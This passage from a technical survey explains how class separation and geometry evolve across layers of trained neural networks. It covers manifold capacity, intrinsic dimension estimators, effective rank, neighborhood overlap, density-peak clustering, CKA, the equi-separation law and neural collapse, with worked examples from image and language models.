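In the extreme case, each class fills an endless flat subspace with $D$ dimensions (a line if $D = 1$). A hyperplane cuts through such a class unless it runs parallel to it, so its weight vector must be perpendicular to all $D$ directions of every class. With randomly oriented classes, this uses up $PD$ of the $N$ dimensions. In the remaining $N - PD$ dimensions the classes behave like points, so the limit is $P = 2(N - PD)$, or

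$$\alpha = \frac{2}{1 + 2D} = \frac{1}{D + 1/2}.$$

For lines the capacity is 2/3, and for ten-dimensional subspaces it is about 0.095.

Measurements use a finite sample of $M$ examples per class. If the examples of a class have nothing in common, separating $P$ classes is as hard as separating $PM$ random points, and the capacity is $2/M$. A sampled class therefore has a capacity between $2/M$ and 2. With 50 examples per class, a layer with no class structure has a capacity of 0.04.

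### Measuring capacity by simulation

The direct method reduces the number of dimensions until separation fails:

1. Record the representations of $M$ examples from each of $P$ classes.
2. Project them onto $n$ random directions.
3. Assign each class to one of two groups at random, and check whether a hyperplane separates the groups.
4. Repeat with new splits and projections to get the separable share, $p_n$.
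5. Search for the number of dimensions $N_c$ at which half of the splits are separable. The capacity is $P/N_c$.

The search in *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) stops when the share is within 0.05 of one half, or after 100 rounds. Chou and colleagues define a simulated capacity from all the $p_n$, but their printed formula divides $P$ by the sum of the $p_n$, which would make capacity fall when separation gets easier. The divisor should be the sum of $1 - p_n$, which is close to $N_c$.

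### Mean-field theory and anchor points

Simulation is slow and doesn't explain why a layer has the capacity it has. The mean-field theory models one class at a time and treats the combined influence of the others as random noise.

Describe each point $S$ of a class by $D + 1$ coordinates. The first $D$ give its offset from the class center, and the last is the center's distance from the origin, which serves as the unit of length and so equals 1. Now draw a vector $T$ of $D + 1$ independent standard normal numbers. It stands for the part of the hyperplane's weight vector that the other classes determine. Then find the smallest correction that puts the whole class on the correct side. The average squared size of the correction gives the capacity:

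$$\frac{1}{\alpha} = \mathbb{E}_T\left[\min_V \lVert V - T\rVert^2 \;:\; V \cdot S \ge 0 \text{ for every } S \text{ in the class}\right].$$

So $1/\alpha$ is the average number of dimensions that a class uses. For a single point, only the last coordinate of $T$ matters. Half the time it has the right sign and needs no correction. Otherwise the correction is its square, which makes the average 1/2 and the capacity 2. For a complete $D$-dimensional subspace, the correction must also cancel the other $D$ coordinates, each of which adds 1 on average, so the total is $D + 1/2$, as before.

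When a correction is necessary, it has the form $V = T + \lambda\tilde S$, where $\lambda$ is positive and $\tilde S$ is a single point in the class's convex hull, called the *anchor point*. The weight vector of the full hyperplane is a weighted sum of anchor points, at most one per class. A class's anchor point moves when the other classes move or change groups. For example, "vase" has a different anchor point when it is split from "head cabbage" than when it is split from "birdhouse".

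Three quantities summarize the geometry:

- *Manifold radius* $R_M$ is the root-mean-square distance of the anchor points from the class center, relative to the center's distance from the origin.
- *Manifold dimension* $D_M$ measures over how many directions the anchor points spread. It is the average of $(t \cdot \hat s)^2$, where $t$ is the first $D$ coordinates of $T$ and $\hat s$ is the unit vector from the center toward the anchor point. A small $D$-dimensional ball has $D_M = D$.
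- *Center correlation* is the average absolute cosine between the centers of two classes. Correlated centers generally lower the capacity.

Unlike the intrinsic dimension covered in the next section, manifold dimension ($D_M$) depends on a class's size as well as its shape. Chung and colleagues computed it for an ellipsoid with 10 long axes and 190 axes a tenth as long. $D_M$ was about 14 when the ellipsoid was small and rose toward 200 as they enlarged it without changing its shape. This happens because a hyperplane can avoid cutting through a large class only by running nearly parallel to it, and then the short axes also contribute to $D_M$.

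### The formula with numbers

For classes with a manifold dimension of about 5 or more, Chung and colleagues found that radius and dimension nearly determine the capacity. If $R_M\sqrt{D_M}$ is also large,

$$\alpha \approx \frac{1 + R_M^{-2}}{D_M}.$$

A longer version does without the second condition. It replaces each class by its center and requires the center to keep a safe distance from the hyperplane:

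$$\frac{1}{\alpha} \approx (1 + \kappa^2)\,\Phi(\kappa) + \kappa\,\phi(\kappa), \qquad \kappa = \frac{R_M\sqrt{D_M}}{\sqrt{1 + R_M^2}},$$

where $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the cumulative distribution and the density of a standard normal variable.

| $R_M$ | $D_M$ | $R_M\sqrt{D_M}$ | Short formula | Longer formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 80 | 12.5 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 3.6 | 0.128 | 0.114 |
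| 0.1 | 20 | 0.45 | 5.05 | 1.04 |

The short formula fails in the last row, where it exceeds the maximum of 2. The first two rows are roughly the values for an early and a late layer of the image classifier AlexNet, described below. By the longer formula, 1,000 dimensions would be enough to separate about 19 classes with the early layer's geometry and about 114 with the late layer's.

Classes with very different shapes can have the same capacity, as *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) also points out. The short formula gives a capacity of 0.1 both for classes with radius 1 and dimension 20 and for classes with radius 0.5 and dimension 50.

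### Image classifiers

Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, applied the theory to AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They averaged their results over five selections of 50 classes. They represented each class either by all of its roughly 1,000 images or by the 10% that scored highest for that class.

In AlexNet with the high-scoring images, manifold dimension fell from more than 80 near the input to about 20 at the final feature layer, and radius shrank from more than 1.4 at the pixels to 0.8. Capacity started at the level of random points and ended about ten times higher. Most of the increase came in the last layers, as it did in VGG-16. The increase depends on both training and real classes. Capacity rose very little with depth in an untrained AlexNet, and it stayed near the pixel-layer level throughout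 the trained network when images were randomly reassigned to classes.

The fall in dimension raised capacity more than the fall in radius did. In the short formula, reducing dimension from 80 to 20 multiplies capacity by 4, while reducing radius from 1.4 to 0.8 multiplies it by 1.7. Cohen and colleagues checked this by replacing the classes with balls that had the measured dimensions but kept the pixel layer's radius. In the last layers, these balls reached 55% of the full capacity. Dimension rose in some intermediate layers before falling.

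Center correlations also decreased with depth in the trained network, but not in the untrained one. Randomizing the positions of the centers while keeping the shapes fixed increased capacity, especially in the early layers.

They also traced the changes to single operations. A ReLU usually reduced radius and center correlation but increased dimension. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest activation in each small patch, reduced radius and dimension but usually increased correlation. The full sequence of convolution, ReLU and pooling had a more consistent effect, lowering correlation and tending to lower radius and dimension. A separability curve plotted after every operation may therefore show reversals that disappear when it is plotted only after each block.

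In a second set of experiments, the researchers made each class by shifting or shearing a single photograph by varying amounts. For the most strongly varied classes, capacity rose almost a hundredfold from pixels to features. Much of the shrinkage in these classes happened in the first convolutional layer, while classes made up of different photographs shrank gradually. Early layers can apparently compensate for simple distortions but not for the variety within a category.

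### Language models

*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* covers BERT, three of its variants and the first GPT model. The classes were the 80 most frequent words in a news corpus, 33 parts of speech, 61 semantic tags, types of named entity, and 22 depths in a sentence's grammatical tree. Each class had 50 word instances. BERT processed the input both with the word visible and with a placeholder hiding it, in which case the model had to predict the word.

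When the word was hidden, capacity rose across BERT's layers for every kind of class except tree depth, as radius, dimension and center correlation all fell. When the word was visible, capacity fell, most steeply for the word classes. BERT's input already separates visible words almost perfectly, and each layer mixes in information from the surrounding words. The direction of a layer-wise trend in a language model can therefore depend on whether the input at the measured position already reveals the class.

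The falling capacity for parts of speech seems to contradict earlier probing work, in which accuracy rose with depth. The amount of training data explains part of this difference. Linear classifiers trained on 80% of the examples also became more accurate with depth, but those trained on only 10% became less accurate. According to the paper, deeper layers separate the different uses of each word while the representations as a whole become more tangled. A probe with plenty of examples could then learn the distinctions word by word. In support of this, capacity rose with depth for visible words that can take at least three parts of speech, where the word alone does not determine the tag. The increase was largest in the middle layers.

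### Networks that memorize wrong labels

Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, used capacity to find where in a network memorization occurs. They trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, after shuffling some of the training labels. They measured capacity at each layer with 50 examples per class and 10 random seeds, grouping the mislabeled images once by their false labels and once by their true ones.

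When test accuracy peaked during training, capacity for the false labels was near the floor of 0.04 at every layer. Capacity for the true labels of the same images rose with depth, even though the network was being trained on the false ones. By the end of training, the network had memorized the false labels. Capacity for them now rose sharply in the last layers and capacity for the true labels dropped there, while the early layers had barely changed.

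Stephenson and colleagues tested this by resetting the weights of the last convolutional layer to their values from earlier in training and leaving all other weights in their final state. The network then reached more than 90% of the best test accuracy from the whole run. This is stronger evidence than the capacity curves alone, because undoing the changes in one late layer removed most of the damage.

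The experiment also shows that high capacity on training images can come from memorization. Capacity depends on whether a hyperplane can separate the sampled points, and a network can arrange its training images so that one does. Measurements of what a layer has learned about a class should therefore use held-out images.

### Kinds of feature learning

Researchers distinguish "lazy" training, in which accuracy improves while the features hardly change, from "rich" training, which reshapes the features. Chou and colleagues used manifold geometry to look for differences within rich training. They varied a scale factor that controls how much training changes the hidden features relative to the readout. They measured mostly the last hidden layer on test data, so their results describe how training changes that layer, not how representations develop with depth.

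In VGG-11 networks trained on CIFAR-10, test accuracy improved under both lazy and rich training, but capacity increased more when training was richer. In a simplified two-layer network after one training step, capacity provably increases with the learning rate, and prediction accuracy provably increases with capacity.

Radius and dimension were more informative than capacity. In two-layer networks, moderately rich training reduced both, while even richer training lowered the dimension further but increased the radius again. In small recurrent networks trained on tasks from neuroscience, different starting weights led to about the same final capacity, but networks that started with low-rank weights (which act along only a few directions) ended with a larger radius and a smaller dimension than the rest. As VGG-11 trained, its accuracy leveled off quickly, but the geometry passed through at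 least four stages. The classes first contracted, then became more aligned with one another, then moved apart, and finally their centers became less correlated.

Chou and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and fitted linear probes for the unfamiliar classes of CIFAR-100. Under the richest training, CIFAR-10 test accuracy kept improving, but probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 dropped sharply, along with capacity. The drop came with a larger radius and stronger alignment between class centers and directions of variation in VGG-11, and with a higher dimension in ResNet-18. These geometric changes help describe each failure after the fact, but two architectures that changed in different ways are too few to establish a general warning sign.

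### Sample size, random splits and cost

The number of examples per class affects every quantity in the theory. $M$ points span at most $M - 1$ directions around their center, so $D_M$ cannot exceed $M - 1$. The high-scoring AlexNet classes had about 100 images each, which limits $D_M$ to about 99. A dimension above 80 in the early layers is close to that limit and probably reflects the sample size as much as the images. Cohen and colleagues therefore emphasize capacity relative to the random-point level $2/M$. It is safe to compare layers using the same examples, but usually not to compare absolute values from two papers.

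Random splits are also unlike most real tasks. Separating one class from all the others puts only a small fraction $f$ of the classes on one side. For small manifolds, Chung and colleagues show that capacity grows roughly like $1/(f\lvert\log f\rvert)$ as $f$ shrinks, far above 2. The gain disappears for large manifolds, once $f$ times the squared radius is well above 1. Correlated centers lower capacity on random splits but can make a specific split easier, such as separating animals from vehicles when all animal classes lie close together.

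The original theory also assumes that the classes vary in unrelated directions. *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (2021) covers the opposite case, where all classes share the same $D$ directions. A hyperplane can then avoid all of them by using up $D$ dimensions in total instead of $PD$. With 5 shared directions in a 100-dimensional layer, even very large classes have a capacity of 1.9, compared with 0.18 if each class had 5 directions of its own. Cohen and colleagues found that correlations between directions of variation had little effect in their networks. Chou and colleagues use a later version of the theory that accounts for such correlations.

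The mean-field method replaces the search over dimensions with one optimization problem for each random vector, so it takes much less computation than simulation. Its estimates also agreed well with simulated capacity in both the image and the language experiments. For wide layers, a random subset of units or a random projection is enough, because radius and dimension hardly changed once Cohen and colleagues used more than several hundred units. However, the capacity estimate leveled off only at around 50 classes, so the original method suits ImageNet better than a ten-class dataset.

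## Dimension, rank and neighborhoods: measurements that need no labels

Probes, scatter ratios and manifold capacity all require labels, so the choice of labels limits what an analyst can find. A probe trained on 300 object classes gives a score for those classes, but it won't reveal that a layer also sorts photographs by brightness. Label-free measurements use only the positions of the points, so they can reveal groupings that nobody thought to annotate. They also work on data with few annotations, such as protein sequences.

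### Intrinsic dimension from two neighbors

The intrinsic dimension of a cloud of points is the number of coordinates needed to describe it locally. A wire bent through a room has intrinsic dimension 1, although every point on it has three coordinates. A common estimator for neural representations is TwoNN (two nearest neighbors):

1. For each of the $N$ points, find the distances $r_{i,1}$ and $r_{i,2}$ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors.
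2. Compute the ratio $\mu_i = r_{i,2}/r_{i,1}$.
3. Estimate the dimension as $\hat d = N / \sum_i \ln \mu_i$.

This works because the number of points within distance $r$ grows as $r^d$ wherever the density is roughly constant. Given the distance to the second neighbor, the first is equally likely to be anywhere inside that radius. It lies within a fraction $1/\mu$ of the radius with probability $\mu^{-d}$, so

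$$P(\mu_i > \mu) = \mu^{-d}.$$

The formula in step 3 gives the value of $d$ that makes the observed ratios most likely. The median ratio is $2^{1/d}$, which is 1.41 in 2 dimensions, 1.035 in 20 and 1.007 in 100. In high dimensions, the estimate therefore depends on very small differences between distances.

The estimated dimension also depends on scale. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) illustrates this with 20,000 points on a spiral, a one-dimensional curve, blurred by noise in the plane. The estimate is 2 when the typical distance between neighbors is smaller than the noise, and 1 when it is more than ten times the noise. Analysts can check larger scales by repeating the estimate on random subsets, whose points lie farther apart, or by using Gride, a generalization of TwoNN that compares the distances to more remote neighbors, such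 as the second and fourth.

### The rise and fall in image classifiers

In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (2019), Ansuini, Laio and colleagues applied TwoNN to 14 ImageNet classifiers from the AlexNet, VGG and ResNet families. They used 500 images from each of seven categories and averaged the estimates across categories. In the VGG and ResNet networks, the average estimate rose to between 100 and 120 at 20–40% of the network's depth, then fell toward the output.

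The dimension estimates for the last hidden layer used about 2,000 training images from all categories. They ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152 to about 25 in AlexNet, although these layers have between 512 and 4,096 units. Networks with lower estimates made fewer errors on test images, with a correlation of 0.94 between dimension and error. This correlation applies to comparisons between networks, however. Doimo compared 895 classes within ResNet-152's output and found dimensions from 13 to 29, with almost no relation to how accurately the network classified each class.

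Two controls link the final fall in dimension to learning. In an untrained VGG-16, the dimension was nearly constant across layers. In a small network that Ansuini and colleagues trained on handwritten digits with shuffled labels, the dimension grew considerably in the second half of the network.

In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, about 200 principal components account for 90% of the variance, while the TwoNN estimate of intrinsic dimension is about 18. The points therefore seem to lie on a surface that curves through many directions. Training can reduce intrinsic dimension without flattening the classes.

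The initial rise may come from the input data. The digit network showed no rise until Ansuini and colleagues added a random brightness to each image, the same for all its pixels. This cut the estimated dimension at the input from about 13 to about 3, and the profile then rose and fell as in the large networks. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) describes the same effect more generally. If one coordinate is stretched far enough, the measured dimension drops to 1, because the points are so spread out along that coordinate that the others hardly affect which points are nearest. A layer that undoes the stretching raises the estimate without adding a coordinate.

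### Transformers

In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) measured the representations of two families of transformers trained without class labels. ESM-2 models fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences, and Image GPT (iGPT) models predict an image pixel by pixel. For each input, they averaged the representations over all positions.

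In ESM-2, the dimension peaked in the first third of the network, at about 20, 25 and 32 for models with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. It then dropped to between 5 and 7 in all three, stayed there for many layers, and climbed back toward its input value at the end. In iGPT, the peaks were about 25, 28 and 32, followed by a minimum near 22 at about 40% of the depth. The two larger iGPT models had a second, shallower peak near the output.

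The return toward the input's dimension makes sense for models that must reconstruct their input. Abstract information is easiest to find in the low-dimensional layers in between. Doimo found that around layer 20 of iGPT, 35% of an image's 30 nearest neighbors belonged to its own class, compared with 0.3% by chance. The figure dropped to about zero by the last layer. AlexNet, which was trained on the labels, reached 37% at its output.

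Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, found a similar early rise followed by a slight decline in the language models Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They used the last-token representations of 10,000 Wikipedia prompts. They cite Cheng and colleagues' *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2025) as an example of work that interprets such patterns as the emergence of abstractions.

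### True dimension cannot rise

Schulte and Rügamer also proved that these rises cannot be increases in the true intrinsic dimension. TwoNN and Gride aim to estimate the pointwise dimension,

$$d(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\ln P(B(x,r))}{\ln r},$$

where $P(B(x,r))$ is the probability that a random input lies within distance $r$ of $x$. Standard layers are Lipschitz, meaning that they stretch distances by at most some constant factor $L$. Every point within $r$ of $x$ therefore lands within $Lr$ of $f(x)$, and the ball of radius $Lr$ around $f(x)$ contains at least as much probability as the original ball. The factor $L$ stops mattering as $r$ shrinks to zero, so the dimension at $f(x)$ is at most the dimension at $x$.

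For language models, the true dimension is uninformative. It is always zero, because finitely many token sequences map to finitely many isolated points.

The estimators are also biased. When Doimo drew 32,000 points uniformly from a 50-dimensional cube, Gride gave 34 using the two nearest neighbors and 30 using the 16th and 32nd. On a two-dimensional square, it gave 1.97 and 1.98. High estimates, which researchers often treat as lower bounds, are useful for comparing layers only if the bias is similar at each layer. Schulte and Rügamer's theorem rules out similar bias wherever the estimate rises between layers.

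The profiles still describe something real, because they recur across independently trained networks. The theorem concerns infinitely small distances, while the estimators use the distances between sampled points, where rescaling some directions relative to others can change the estimate. Schulte and Rügamer found that, in the early layers of the three language models, the distances to near and far neighbors grew by similar amounts. If two distances are 1 and 1.5, adding 10 to both reduces their ratio from 1.5 to about 1.05, which raises the estimated dimension, while multiplying both by 10 would not change the ratio or the estimate.

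The entropy of the eigenvalue spectrum, which measures how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions, matched the pattern most closely. It also rose in early layers and fell in later ones. Layer width could not explain the pattern because it was 4,096 throughout, and neither could the average cosine similarity between prompts, which changed little with depth.

### Effective rank

Effective rank turns this kind of entropy into a number of directions. Put the representations of all inputs in a matrix, one row per input, and compute its singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$, which give the size of the data along perpendicular directions. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, use the definition

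$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right).$$

If $k$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, every nonzero share is $1/k$, the entropy is $\ln k$, and the effective rank is $k$. For example, singular values of 10, 10 and 10 give an effective rank of 3. With values of 8, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.64, and the effective rank is 1.9. The ordinary rank is 3 in both cases.

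Some versions of effective rank compute the shares from the squared singular values, which are proportional to variances. This lowers the second example's score to 1.2, so values from two papers may not be comparable. Subtracting the mean first also matters, because an offset shared by all the vectors would otherwise add one very large singular value and lower the effective rank. In Pythia-6.9B, the average cosine similarity between unrelated prompts was about 0.8, which implies that most of each vector's length comes from such an offset.

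Effective rank and intrinsic dimension measure different things. Points spread evenly around a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because a circle is a curve, and an effective rank of 2, because it spans two directions.

A high effective rank doesn't make a layer useful, since pure noise also spreads over many directions. Batra and colleagues tested whether they could use such statistics to pick the best layer of a text encoder for a task. Over 383 test settings, choosing by effective rank gained 0.45 percentage points over using the last layer, out of a possible gain of 3.00, while choosing by intrinsic dimension lost 0.90 points.

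### Neighborhood overlap

Dimension and rank describe one layer at a time. Neighborhood overlap compares two. Let $\mathcal{N}_k^l(i)$ be the $k$ nearest neighbors of input $i$ at layer $l$. The overlap between layers $l$ and $m$ is the average share of neighbors they have in common:

$$\chi_k^{l,m} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|\mathcal{N}_k^l(i) \cap \mathcal{N}_k^m(i)|}{k}.$$

A value of 1 means that every input keeps the same neighbors, though their order may change. An analyst can also compare a layer with the labels, as in the iGPT result above, by counting how many of each input's neighbors share its class. In the larger ESM-2 models, Valeriani and colleagues found that the overlap between consecutive layers was about 0.5 around the dimension peak and above 0.9 on the plateau, and much of the reorganization therefore happens early.

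High-dimensional point clouds tend to contain hubs, points that are near neighbors of a large share of the others. *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues, 2020) reports an extreme case at layer 34 of ResNet-152, where one image was among the 30 nearest neighbors of 75,663 of the 90,000 images. The hubs were mostly simple pictures, such as a dot or blob on a plain background. Two layers with the same hubs can have a high neighborhood overlap even if they arrange the other images differently.

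### Density peaks in ResNet-152

The same study followed how clusters form in ResNet-152. Doimo and colleagues took 300 training images from each of 300 ImageNet classes and searched each layer for density peaks, regions where points crowd together more than in their surroundings:

1. Estimate the density around each point as $\rho_i = k/(N\omega_d r_{i,k}^d)$, where $r_{i,k}$ is the distance to the $k$-th neighbor (here $k = 30$), $d$ is the intrinsic dimension and $\omega_d$ is the volume of a $d$-dimensional ball of radius 1.
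2. Mark a point as a peak if it is denser than all its $k$ neighbors and is not a neighbor of any denser point.
3. Assign every other point to the same peak as its nearest denser neighbor.
4. Find the densest point on the border between two peaks, called the saddle. If the drop from peak to saddle is within statistical error, merge the two.

No step uses labels. The researchers brought them in afterward to see what each peak contained.

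| Layer | Main density peaks | Neighbors from the same class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | Two, roughly light and dark images | Near 0 |
| 34 | One | Near 0 |
| 97 | Two, mostly animals and mostly objects | Near 0 |
| 142 | The same two, with 97% of the images | 10% |
| 145 | Groups such as insects, arachnids and cars | 20% |
| 148 | More groups, such as birds and ships, and some single classes | 50% |
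| 153 (output) | Roughly one per class | 83% |

The network first removes the division by brightness, which doesn't help with classification. It then separates animals from objects. Individual classes separate only in the last dozen layers, and similar classes stay together longest. The output still reflects this order. Joining the peaks with the highest saddles between them produces a tree that separates mammals from other animals and places similar dog breeds side by side.

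To compare the peaks with the labels, Doimo and colleagues used the adjusted Rand index. It counts the pairs of images that the clusters and the labels both group together or both keep apart, and corrects for chance. A score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the chance level. For animals versus objects, the score rose to 0.22 by layer 142 and then dropped to 0. Even 0.22 is far from a clean division, since it would mean that about 73% of the images were in the right peak if the two peaks were equal in size and equally pure. For the 300 classes, the score stayed at 0 until layer 142 and ended at 0.55.

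### Clusters compared with probes

Doimo trained linear probes on five sixths of the same images and validated them on the rest. Accuracy in separating animals from objects rose almost linearly with depth and leveled off around layer 124. Accuracy on the 300 classes also rose almost linearly, but leveled off only after layer 151.

From layer 124 on, the broad probe's accuracy is about the same at every layer, so it can't show where the division into animals and objects is the main structure. A hyperplane that separates two large clusters still separates them after each has broken into a hundred small ones, as long as the pieces stay on their side. The clustering score is highest between about layers 124 and 142, while the two large groups are still whole, and falls when they break up, because most pairs of animals are then in different clusters. The tree at the output shows that the network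 still distinguishes animals from objects after this fall.

Probes also detect structure that clustering misses. The fine-class probe improved throughout the network, including in layers well before any class had its own density peak. A hyperplane can partly or fully separate classes even if the density between them never dips.

The clustering results also depend on the settings and the network. When Doimo let the neighborhood size vary from point to point, the input had 49 peaks instead of four, but most contained only a few images. In a vision transformer, class peaks emerged more gradually, starting in the middle of the network. ResNet-152 also changed more gradually on CIFAR-10, where neighbors began to share classes at layer 34, so the late, sudden split is not a general rule for deep classifiers.

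### CKA and what it overlooks

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is another similarity index for two layers, and it gives a smoother picture of the same network. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two layers' representations of the same inputs, one row per input, after subtracting each column's mean. Linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert},$$

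where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. An equivalent method is to compute the inner product of every pair of inputs at each layer and take the cosine between the two resulting tables. The index runs from 0 to 1. Like separation fuzziness, CKA stays the same if a layer is rotated or multiplied by a constant, but other reversible linear maps can alter it.

On 5,000 ImageNet images, Doimo found that linear CKA between each layer of ResNet-152 and the output increased steadily from the early layers, but neighborhood overlap with the output stayed near zero until layer 142. The change looks gradual or sudden depending partly on the scale of the measurement. Linear CKA mainly reflects large-scale arrangement, such as the gradual separation of animals from objects, while overlap reflects each image's immediate surroundings. CKA with a Gaussian kernel falls between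 the two, and narrowing the kernel made the transition sharper.

Linear CKA also gives most weight to the directions with the greatest variance. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated directions with variances 100 and 1, and the next layer keeps the first but replaces the second with independent noise of the same variance. The CKA between the two layers is then $100^2/(100^2 + 1^2) = 0.9999$. If the class depended only on the second direction, a probe would drop from perfect accuracy to chance even though CKA is almost 1.

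A single outlier can have a similar effect. When two layers have one unit each, CKA is the squared correlation between their activations. If those activations are independent random numbers with variance 1 for 999 inputs, CKA is close to 0. Adding one input with an activation of 100 in both layers raises the correlation to about 0.91 and CKA to about 0.83, although the layers are still unrelated for the other 999 inputs. Recomputing CKA without the most extreme inputs, and again after rescaling the units to equal variance, is therefore a useful check.

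## How class separation grows from layer to layer in trained classifiers

Probes and density peaks showed two different patterns in how ResNet-152 separates its classes. Scatter ratios show a third, falling so regularly from layer to layer in some networks that one number describes the whole curve.

### A constant factor per layer

He and Su trained fully connected networks of 4, 8 and 20 layers on Fashion-MNIST and computed the separation fuzziness $D$ of the training images after each layer. Every layer reduced it by roughly the same factor $\rho$:

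$$D_l = \rho^l D_0, \qquad \log D_l = \log D_0 - l\,\log\frac{1}{\rho}.$$

In the second form, the separation curve is a straight line, which He and Su call the law of equi-separation. In the 20-layer network trained with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, $\rho$ was 0.818, so $D$ halves every $\ln 2/\ln(1/0.818) = 3.45$ layers and falls about 45-fold between the input and the last hidden layer. Across three depths and three training methods, the correlation between $\log D$ and layer number ranged from −0.997 to −1.000.

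These correlations are less impressive than they look, because any steadily falling curve has a correlation near −1. If $\log D$ fell by 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 13 units over seven layers, it would fall thirteen times as much in the last layer as in the first, but the correlation would still be −0.96. He and Su's own example of a network that breaks the law has a correlation of −0.971. They trained the first ten layers of that network with the last ten frozen, and then did the reverse. So only values extremely close to −1 are evidence for the law, though the values they report are that close.

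The choice of networks is a bigger concern, because He and Su tried five or seven learning rates for each training method and kept the network that fit the law best. Their main results therefore show that networks can separate classes evenly, but not how often they do.

### Where the law holds

The law applies to training images late in training. In an untrained network, $D$ may even rise with depth. Early in training, the lower layers improve fastest, and the upper layers catch up later. In the 20-layer network, the curve was nearly straight after 100 passes through the training data (correlation −0.996), but $D$ at the last hidden layer kept falling until after pass 400.

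The architecture matters too:

| Network | Separation curve |
|---|---|
| Fully connected, with batch normalization | Nearly straight |
| Fully connected, without batch normalization | Often unclear, and the network is hard to train |
| AlexNet and VGG | Roughly straight, and clearer after changes to filter size and channel count |
| Small residual networks | Straight from block to block, but not from layer to layer |
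| DenseNet161 | Straight from block to block |
| ResNet18 | Less clear than in shallower residual networks |
| BERT, fine-tuned to classify sentiment | No such pattern |

The blocks in the small residual networks had two or three layers each. He and Su take the straight blockwise curves as a sign that the block is the network's basic functional unit. That may be right, since blocks of three layers also reduced $D$ more than blocks of two. But an analyst who can choose between layers and blocks after seeing the curves is more likely to find a straight line by chance.

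A deeper network multiplies $D$ by more factors of $\rho$, but $\rho$ itself can rise with depth, so adding layers doesn't always lower the final $D$. The depth that gave the lowest final $D$ increased with the difficulty of the data, from 6 layers on MNIST to 10 on Fashion-MNIST and 12 on CIFAR-10.

He and Su also argue that even separation makes a network robust. Suppose two layers together reduce $D$ to 1% of its starting value, and a disturbance of the weights adds 0.01 to each layer's ratio. The final $D$ rises to 1.21% of its starting value if both ratios were 0.1, and to 1.53% if they were 0.5 and 0.02. Equal ratios always minimize this increase. The argument assumes that every layer's ratio changes by the same absolute amount, which He and Su concede is improbable. If each ratio grew by the same percentage instead, $D$ would rise by the same proportion in even and uneven networks.

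Some evidence suggests that networks whose class separation grows evenly across layers perform better on test data. The network trained in two stages, with some layers frozen in each, and an ordinarily trained network both labeled all their CIFAR-10 training images correctly, but the ordinary network scored 23.85% on test images and the other 19.67%. Both scores are very low, and freezing layers could hurt test accuracy for reasons unrelated to evenness.

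### Neural collapse at the last hidden layer

The straight curve ends in a state with a structure of its own. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a network already labels essentially all its training images correctly. They called this period the terminal phase, and found that the last hidden layer moves toward a simple geometry, which they named neural collapse. Let $m_k = \bar x_k - \bar x$ be the mean of class $k$ measured from the overall mean. Neural collapse has four properties:

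1. **Variability collapse.** The examples of a class converge to their class mean, so $SS_w \to 0$.
2. **Symmetric class means.** All $m_k$ approach the same length, and the cosine between any two approaches $-1/(K-1)$.
3. **Self-duality.** The final classifier's weight vector for each class lines up with $m_k$, up to a common scale.
4. **Nearest class center.** The network's decision comes to match a simple rule, which picks the class whose mean is closest.

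The cosine in the second property is the lowest that all pairs can have at once. The $m_k$ sum to zero when the classes are equally large. If they also have equal length and the same angle $\theta$ between every pair, the squared length of their sum is proportional to $K + K(K-1)\cos\theta$, and setting this to zero gives $\cos\theta = -1/(K-1)$. Three class means are therefore 120° apart, and ten are about 96° apart. This arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame.

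Papyan and colleagues saw all four trends in VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on seven image datasets, including ImageNet. For each architecture and dataset, they kept the network with the lowest test error, so they did not select for collapse. Test accuracy and robustness to small malicious changes in the input also improved during the terminal phase.

In *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022), Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed point out that the deepest representations in real networks usually vary less within classes than intermediate ones do, but don't converge to an exact collapse.

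Collapse on the training images also doesn't guarantee collapse on new ones. In *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, Sakamoto and Sato (2025) bound test error using the within-class variance of the whole population of images, then bound how far that variance can differ from the training set's. They also show that collapse can come long after the network has fit its training data, depending on the strength of weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights. They use this delay to explain grokking, in which test accuracy jumps long after training loss has leveled off.

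### Collapse in the layers below

Neural collapse appears gradually in earlier layers. In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023) tracked three of its four properties, all but self-duality, through a six-layer fully connected network, VGG11 and ResNet18. They used five image datasets and measured only training images. The degree of collapse generally increased with depth, but the properties developed at different rates.

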